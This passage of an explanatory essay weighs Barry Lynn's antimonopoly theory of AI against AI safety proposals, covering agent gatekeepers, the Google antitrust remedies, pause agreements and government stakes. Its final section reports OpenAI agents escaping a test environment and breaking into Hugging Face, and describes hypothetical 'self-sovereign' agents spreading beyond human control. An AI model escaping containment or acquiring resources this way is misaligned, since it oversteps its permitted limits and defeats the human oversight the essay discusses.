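Lynn's own argument about data concerns who owns it, and does not depend on whether data gives a company an advantage. He told Hendrix in 2024 that Google can follow people with Android phones everywhere they walk or drive. Governments used to collect this kind of information themselves to decide where to put a traffic light or an extra lane. During the pandemic, people's searches gave early warning of some aspects of the disease. Lynn concludes that information about how the public behaves as a whole "properly belongs to the public," even though Google keeps it to itself.

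Lynn thinks it would take years to open the data safely to researchers and other businesses, because somebody would have to create institutions to control access. Blocking Google from using it to manipulate people is much simpler, he said, and "can be done tomorrow." Google had objected that sharing data would violate privacy. By Lynn's account, the Justice Department answered that Google should not have access to such data either, and this encouraged him.

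A ban of this kind would limit Google's power over individuals, but it wouldn't help rivals build better products, because they still couldn't use the data. Opening the data would help rivals, but it would also let more companies track people. The ban would also be harder to carry out than Lynn suggests, because Google can use a phone's location both to choose an advertisement and to warn a driver about traffic. If a court barred every use, drivers would lose the traffic warnings, and if it barred only manipulation, it would have to define the term. Lynn's claim of public ownership is also more plausible for totals, such as the number of cars that cross a bridge each morning, than for information about individuals, such as one driver's route.

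### AI agents

In November 2026 the Open Markets Institute turned to AI agents in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*. Colville (2026) explains its reasoning in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*. AI companies hope that a single assistant will replace the dozens of apps and websites people now use to shop, book holidays, read news and write to their friends. If one or two companies controlled such assistants, merchants would have to go through them to reach customers. The owner of an agent could charge merchants a high commission, favor partners and advertisers, or use what it knows about a shopper to set a personal price.

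This is the same power the bridge owner has, but it is harder to see. Someone who searches for shoes gets a page of shops and may notice that one is missing. If an agent buys the shoes for them, neither the customer nor the missing shop may ever find out why that shop was left out.

Colville expects existing gatekeepers to win this market because they can build agents into products that people already use. A chart with the article lists 29 Google products around its Gemini assistant, including Android, Chrome, Gmail and Maps, and 18 Microsoft products around Copilot, including Windows, Word and LinkedIn. It marks whether the company uses each product to steer people toward its own services, connects it to the assistant in a way rivals cannot, does both or does neither. Because the chart allows for products where the company does neither, there may be fewer than 29 and 18 tied products.

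The results so far only partly fit the forecast. France's competition authority found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic controlled more than 84 percent of the AI agent sector, according to Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026). That is very concentrated, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the old gatekeepers. Microsoft, Meta, Apple and everyone else shared less than 16 percent, despite Microsoft's 18 products. Colville notes that Apple, which controls the iPhone, is still struggling to make its assistant Siri work. But the authority published its figure in July 2026, when the big companies had only just begun to release agents for ordinary consumers. Bundling may matter more to those consumers than it did to the experts who used agents first.

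ICLE's *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* grants that concerns about dominant platforms remain important, but argues that AI could change how companies connect buyers and sellers, and that rules written for today's platforms could soon be outdated. For example, depending on whom it serves, an agent that compares prices across the whole internet could weaken Amazon's power to decide which products shoppers see first.

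Sally Hubbard, a senior fellow at Open Markets, examined that question in another report. According to the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, she wants policymakers to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users know when an agent is working for a corporation. Disclosure is the weaker protection. The farmers at Moorefield knew whose interests the plant served, but this did them little good because they had nowhere else to sell.

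So that users can leave, Von Thun and Hanley would require companies to let them take their data to a rival AI service. They also suggest separating the ownership of AI models and operating systems. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation stop model providers from picking the winners* proposes neutrality rules for companies that supply models to other developers while competing with them. The rules would apply to Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Google. The article also reports that the European Commission decided not to extend the Digital Markets Act to generative AI services.

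### Two illegal monopolies and no breakup

The main legal test of these ideas so far has been the American court cases against Google. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, and Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that it had illegal monopolies in advertising technology, the software that sells ad space on websites. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. A year later, as ABC News reported in *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026), Brinkema refused to make Google sell parts of its advertising system.

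Montoya, Lynn's co-author on the 2023 report, describes the second decision in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (2026). The government wanted Google to sell its advertising exchange and the tool that publishers use to offer ad space on it. Brinkema thought a breakup would be too complex, that courts do not use breakups to remedy unlawful tying, and that data sharing and interoperability could achieve the same result. She also faulted the government for not securing a buyer. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her conclusion that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed."

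AI influenced both decisions. Mehta reasoned that well-funded chatbot companies had begun to compete with Google for some of the questions people used to type into a search engine, and he was reluctant to remake a market that was already changing. Brinkema thought AI could "threaten the stability and growth" of display advertising on the open web, although she accepted that it had affected it less than search. Montoya objects that Google has grown stronger in search since Mehta's ruling. Brinkema's point also has a weakness, because a shrinking market isn't necessarily more competitive. If chatbots answer questions without sending readers to websites, publishers will have less advertising space to sell, but they may depend on Google just as much to sell it.

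In *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?* (2026), a discussion published by Hendrix, Lynn said both judges had "chickened out." In his view, they faced the biggest corporation in history alone, surrounded by opinion that Google had shaped, and did not follow their own findings. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust enforcer who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, put more of the blame on the government. He said its lawyers had concentrated on proving that Google broke the law and had not assembled engineers who could answer the claim that Google's systems were nearly impossible to separate. Against that claim, he pointed out that Google advertises how good its AI is at rewriting code.

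Lynn agreed with nearly all of this and said that the Justice Department had done a poor job of explaining how easy a separation could be. That undercuts his charge of cowardice, because even a brave judge might refuse a breakup after hearing detailed evidence that it is dangerous and little evidence that it is easy. Kshirsagar's explanation is also more useful to the next government that brings such a case, which could act on it by hiring engineers but would have no say in how brave the judge is.

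The advertising decision was only a partial defeat for Lynn, who puts non-discrimination before breakups, because Brinkema ordered a good deal of non-discrimination. Google's publisher tool must work with rival exchanges as it does with Google's own, and its main tool for buying ads may not favor Google's exchange unless that serves the advertiser's goals. A monitor and a technical committee will oversee compliance. But the order lasts six years instead of the fifteen the government wanted, and Brinkema rejected almost all the provisions against retaliation. On Lynn's theory, that omission may matter more than the lack of a breakup, because a publisher who suspects Google of breaking the rules still has to decide whether it is safe to complain.

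### Rivals that rent from the giants

The 2023 diagnosis has proved only partly right. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field alongside Google, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, finds that the makers of language models have repeatedly overtaken one another while prices have fallen, though it still sees structural risks to competition. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

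Lynn never thought that a monopolist had to charge high prices, so the falling prices do not refute him. The changes in which company leads are a bigger problem for the diagnosis, because a company that could control the direction of AI through its infrastructure would not let the companies renting that infrastructure overtake it. Von Thun and Hanley's prediction about partnerships has also matched events poorly. Colville reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released personal agents since mid-2026, so the startups now compete directly with companies that finance them.

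AI labs still depend on Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which supplied the billions of dollars that von Thun and Hanley counted in 2024 and much of the computing power. But a lab with several suppliers is in a better position than a farmer with one buyer. Both Google and Amazon have backed Anthropic. OpenAI, which once had to use Microsoft's cloud exclusively, announced in November 2025 that it would buy $38 billion of computing power from Amazon. A cloud company that cut off such a customer would also lose a lot of revenue and damage its own investment.

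Smaller companies have less protection. If Anthropic or OpenAI withdrew its model from a startup, the startup could switch to an open-weight model and lose a few months of progress. But it would still need computers to run the model, and most startups would have to rent them from a large cloud provider. Open Markets' case for a duty to serve everyone is therefore stronger for cloud computing than for models.

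## What would this theory put first in AI governance, and where does it conflict with AI safety proposals?

In the summary of its 2023 report, the Open Markets Institute urged regulators to set a clear hierarchy of goals for AI, starting with threats to individual liberty and democratic institutions. It also urged them to use existing laws where possible and ask for new laws and agencies only where strictly necessary. *AI and Market Concentration*, a brief for the institute by Courtney Radsch and Max von Thun, identifies the relevant existing laws as those on privacy, copyright, consumer protection, labor and the environment.

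The 2023 summary lists a ban on discrimination by gatekeepers first, but does not say that the ban is more important than the other measures. Lynn does rank it above them, because he thinks a company can govern people even after a breakup if it may still treat each of them differently.

People who worry most about losing control of AI, or about someone using it to kill on a large scale, start from what a model can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes one such agenda in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wants the law to require tests for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI that automates its own research and development. Other safety proposals would license developers or limit how they train their largest models.

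The two agendas would often lead regulators to investigate different companies. If a startup with no market power trained a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, Amodei's tests should detect the danger, but a regulator following Lynn's priorities would have little reason to examine the company. If Google's assistant quietly steered shoppers away from a store whose owner had criticized Google, Lynn would call it a threat to liberty, but the model could still pass all four of Amodei's tests.

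### Where extinction ranks

According to the summary of the 2023 report, people cannot fully understand or address the "real and urgent harms posed by AI" without considering monopoly. The harms listed in the summary do not include extinction or loss of control. The Open Markets Institute's current program, *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest*, adds the displacement of workers and the capture of public infrastructure, but it also mentions neither danger. These omissions do not mean that the institute denies either danger.

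The AI Now Institute, which held the launch event for the 2023 report with Open Markets, has given a political reason for such a ranking. Its *A Roadmap for Action* points to a growing consensus that movements build power by focusing on working people's material conditions. Extinction is hard to fit into that strategy because nobody has experienced it. An essay in the progressive outlet Common Dreams disagrees and urges progressives to make democratic control of advanced AI a central demand, warning that the race to build systems more capable than people could create risks "that make every other victory impossible to sustain." This is a good argument against putting extinction last, even for someone who thinks it unlikely. It does not show that antimonopoly work should wait, since a government could do both.

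Open Markets has moved closer to the safety debate. When Senator Chuck Schumer published a plan for AI legislation, the institute told the rest of Congress to ignore it. The institute's *Senator Schumer’s New AI Roadmap Falls Short* called antimonopoly law the most effective way to protect democracy. In October 2026, Daniel Hanley, a legal analyst at Open Markets, and Arnav Rao took up a concern of safety advocates, the speed of AI development, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption as "a ruse," but they also proposed a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington." At least some of Lynn's colleagues now treat the pace of AI as something to govern, though the institute has not announced a new ranking of its priorities.

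### Licensing can protect the companies that already have licenses

Suppose the tests for a license cost $20 million. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of its revenue on them, while a startup with $40 million would spend half. Axios expected Amodei's proposals to bring new accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its dominance. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a similar charge from David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, that scrutiny of open-weight models could amount to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

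Amodei replies that open-weight models are harder to keep safe. Once a developer has released the weights, it can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters see this lack of control as the main strength of open models, because no single company can decide who uses them. A small developer short of money also has a strong reason to skip expensive tests if the law allows it.

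Exempting small companies would protect competition but would become riskier as the technology gets cheaper, because the exemption would cover increasingly capable models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) describes a home computer that can run a model with 120 billion parameters and says the model approaches the capability of the best systems.

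A government could reduce the conflict by paying for the tests itself and holding every developer to the same published standard, which would apply Lynn's non-discrimination rule to licenses. This would remove the difference in cost and much of the regulator's discretion, but a delay of several months would still hurt a startup more than it would hurt Google.

A similar problem arises with customers. The Bulletin argues that a very powerful system cannot be open to everyone, allow anonymous use and be safe all at once, because no responsible company would give an unverified stranger the ability to help make a pathogen. A duty to serve all comers can still allow checks on customers. A railroad with that duty can make every shipper declare explosives, and the law could likewise put every biologist through the same check before giving access to dangerous capabilities. Under Lynn's theory, a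 public body would have to set the rules for this check, because a company that decided for itself which biologists to trust could punish its critics.

Lynn's institute has a stronger case for using existing law when a new agency might do nothing. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a federal bill that would create an emergency power to shut AI down, give enforcement to a single Under Secretary of Commerce and permanently override state laws. He warns that if that official had no interest in enforcing the law, nobody else could. Antitrust law is less exposed to this problem because states and private plaintiffs can also sue. But neither antitrust nor copyright law lets an official stop a model on the grounds that it could help someone make a virus, so safety advocates need some new law whatever they think of new agencies.

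### More companies may mean a faster race

A joint slowdown gets harder as the number of AI labs grows. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites the philosopher Amanda Askell and her co-authors, who described the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem in which all the labs would benefit from cooperating, but each believes it gains by defecting. If each lab had a 90 percent chance of keeping a promise to pause, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would keep it would be about 73 percent with three labs and 35 percent with ten. Real labs watch each other, so one defection would probably cause more.

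Lynn and his colleagues favor equal access to chips and cloud computing, which would help more companies join the race to train advanced models. Spreading chip production across more manufacturers and countries, which Lynn wants for resilience, would also make a limit on training harder to enforce. Inspectors can now learn a great deal from TSMC and Nvidia about where the most advanced chips went. If there were four manufacturers in four countries, inspectors would need the cooperation of four governments.

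But the industry is already concentrated, and its leaders are still racing. Two companies can race as hard as ten if each is afraid of losing to the other. Mergers would end the race only if they left a single company, and then no rival could overtake it if it became reckless. One lab stopping alone doesn't solve the problem either. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is," and its warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

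The number of AI companies would matter less if a binding rule covered all of them and regulators could monitor compliance. A government could then disperse power and slow the AI race at the same time, but it would have to put the rule in place before helping more companies reach the frontier.

American rules would not bind China, and the Trump administration has cited this as a reason not to pause, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Von Thun and Audrey Stienon, both of Open Markets, distrust such arguments. In an April 2026 article summarized by the Open Markets Institute, they warned that policies built around "winning" a global race threaten the democratic values that AI is supposed to help defend. They are right that a government can use a foreign rival to excuse almost any favor to its own companies, but their warning gives a Chinese lab no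 reason to slow down. The AI Futures Project's safety proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, recommends moving from American limits to international ones as early as feasible.

### The fight over an antitrust waiver

In September 2026 this disagreement became a legal dispute. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down and asking the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. He wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company did not intend to wait for one. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

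On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, accusing them of violating the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the companies' decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent.

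If a court accepts that reasoning, a company that asks whether cooperation is legal will create evidence against itself. This supports a worry in another Lawfare article that the perception of antitrust risk alone can deter cautious companies from cooperating. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources among the kinds of cooperation at stake. Lawfare suggests that Congress create safe harbors for such work, or copy the existing exemption that lets companies share cybersecurity information.

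An exemption had some support in the Senate (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but enforcers were hostile. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. That request was much broader than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay, and the difference helps explain why both Open Markets and the Trump administration objected.

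It is also unclear whether the companies need an antitrust waiver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether the law should treat an agreement among rivals to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. One answer it offered them was that existing antitrust principles are enough. The lawyer Evan Miller came close to that position in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writing that companies already had more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested, through several routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

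Whether Lynn's theory conflicts with a safety agreement between AI companies depends largely on what they agree to do. If Google tells Anthropic about a trick that makes models reveal how to build a weapon, both can fix the flaw and go on competing. If they agree to hold back their next models for six months, a few executives have decided how fast the technology will develop. Lynn's theory gives a reason to object to that agreement even if the executives are right about the danger, because they would be governing an industry with no public authority over them.

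A slowdown ordered by the government would fit Lynn's theory best. The complaint stresses that Congress has enacted no exemption and that no agency compelled the companies to act, so companies obeying a public order would be in a much stronger legal position. But the Trump administration has largely resisted binding rules, so for now the realistic alternative to a private pause may be no pause. If the danger is as close as Amodei fears, rejecting a private pause on principle could be a terrible mistake. A temporary exemption would be easier to defend if a public official attended the talks, the companies had to publish what they agreed, and the exemption expired unless Congress renewed it.

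### Where the two agendas agree

Some safety groups share Lynn's fear of concentrated power. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for AI Action Plan* asks for both mandatory off-switches on advanced AI and antitrust enforcement to stop "a small handful of tech monopolies" from controlling its development. Both sides also distrust voluntary promises. Amodei wants the law to require tests, and Open Markets objects to leaving essential infrastructure to the "arbitrary terms of service of private monopolies."

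Open Markets includes liability among its rules for AI, which would also serve the safety agenda. A company that expects to pay for the damage its model does has a reason to test that model, whether the victim is a merchant or a hospital. Liability works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns and a lawsuit may no longer be possible.

Resilience is another shared aim. The Open Markets Institute told the White House in March 2025 that concentration creates single points of failure. If thousands of hospitals and banks relied on the same model, one hidden flaw or successful attack could affect all of them. Safety researchers therefore have as much reason as Lynn to want several independently built systems.

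Safety advocates also recognize that a government could abuse the powers they want to give it. The AI Futures Project describes a scheme in which companies would have an incentive to use safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient, because doing so would lower their official risk levels. It considers a well-run version ideal but warns that subjective judgments of risk make the scheme "less robust to government malice and/or incompetence." Lynn has expressed much the same fear about Trump and the big platforms.

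### Should the government own AI companies?

In June 2026 President Trump announced that his administration was exploring equity stakes in major AI companies, similar to an earlier proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders. OpenAI then offered the government 5 percent of the company. Sam Altman said this would give Americans a share of AI's gains, but Sebastian Mallaby suggested in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* that Altman might be trying to win over the government. By November the government held stakes in 40 companies across the economy. Klaassen (2026) described these stakes in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* as bids for control with no exit strategy.

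On November 17, Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) called government equity stakes in AI corporations "fundamentally unworkable." Lynn's theory suggests that an antimonopolist would object because a government that owns part of a company profits from its dominance. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $50 billion, and an antitrust order that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the government $5 billion. That is a small sum for the US Treasury, so the political danger is probably greater than the financial one. A president could offer a company protection in return for favors, and the company could use the government's stake to argue against strict regulation.

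Opponents of Lynn's school have reached a similar conclusion. Truth on the Market's *Don't Put the Government on the Cap Table*, published by ICLE, warns that public stakes would make the government part owner of companies that shape what Americans "ask, read, write, and believe." *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) supports public stakes and argues that critics overlook their civic benefits. Such stakes could spread AI's profits more widely, but they wouldn't make anybody independent, just as owning a little JBS stock wouldn't have freed a farmer at Moorefield from worrying about his ranking.

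Nationalization would go further by removing the private owner. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that public ownership could align the companies' models with democratic values instead of profit. Public ownership would also let the government slow both labs without an antitrust waiver. But it would give the power that Lynn fears in private hands to a state that already controls the police and the courts. Lynn admires the Statute of Monopolies partly because it limited the king, so he would be unlikely to welcome a president who controlled the AI models that the country relied on most for answers.

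In a May 2026 report, the Open Markets Institute urged policymakers to prepare for the AI bubble to burst, the same financial collapse that Schneier and Sanders have in mind. It opposed bailouts, but its position is closer to theirs than it looks, because a government could buy a failing lab cheaply without rescuing its shareholders.

Open Markets supports some public ownership. Its legal director, Sandeep Vaheesan, wants more of it in electric power, and the institute supports public computing capacity for startups and universities. Public ownership suits computing better than chatbots because a public data center can rent the same machines to everyone on the same terms, while a government that owned a chatbot would have to decide how it answers political questions. The safety drawback of public computing is that it could bring more developers into the AI race, though the government could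 require safety tests from anyone who used its machines to train a large model.

### A dangerous system that no monopolist owns

Lynn's theory is least useful when an AI system is dangerous regardless of who owns it. Axios reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has written about "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. Such an agent would have no owner for a court to break up, fine or order to treat people equally. Requiring cloud companies to serve every paying customer might help the agent, unless the law also required the companies to check that a person was responsible for each account.

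The danger can also arise without an existing monopoly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI paused part of its work on advanced models. OpenAI is very large, but a small lab with equally capable agents and equally weak containment could have had the same accident. If OpenAI had been split into three companies, each would still have needed to contain its agents.

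Lynn's theory can help decide who should hold the power to shut down an AI system and how the law should restrain those who hold it. It offers no way to find out whether a model is dangerous, control it during a test, or stop it once copies are running on thousands of computers. Whatever a government did about monopoly, it would need safety researchers' tests and technical methods for these tasks, and those are still imperfect.
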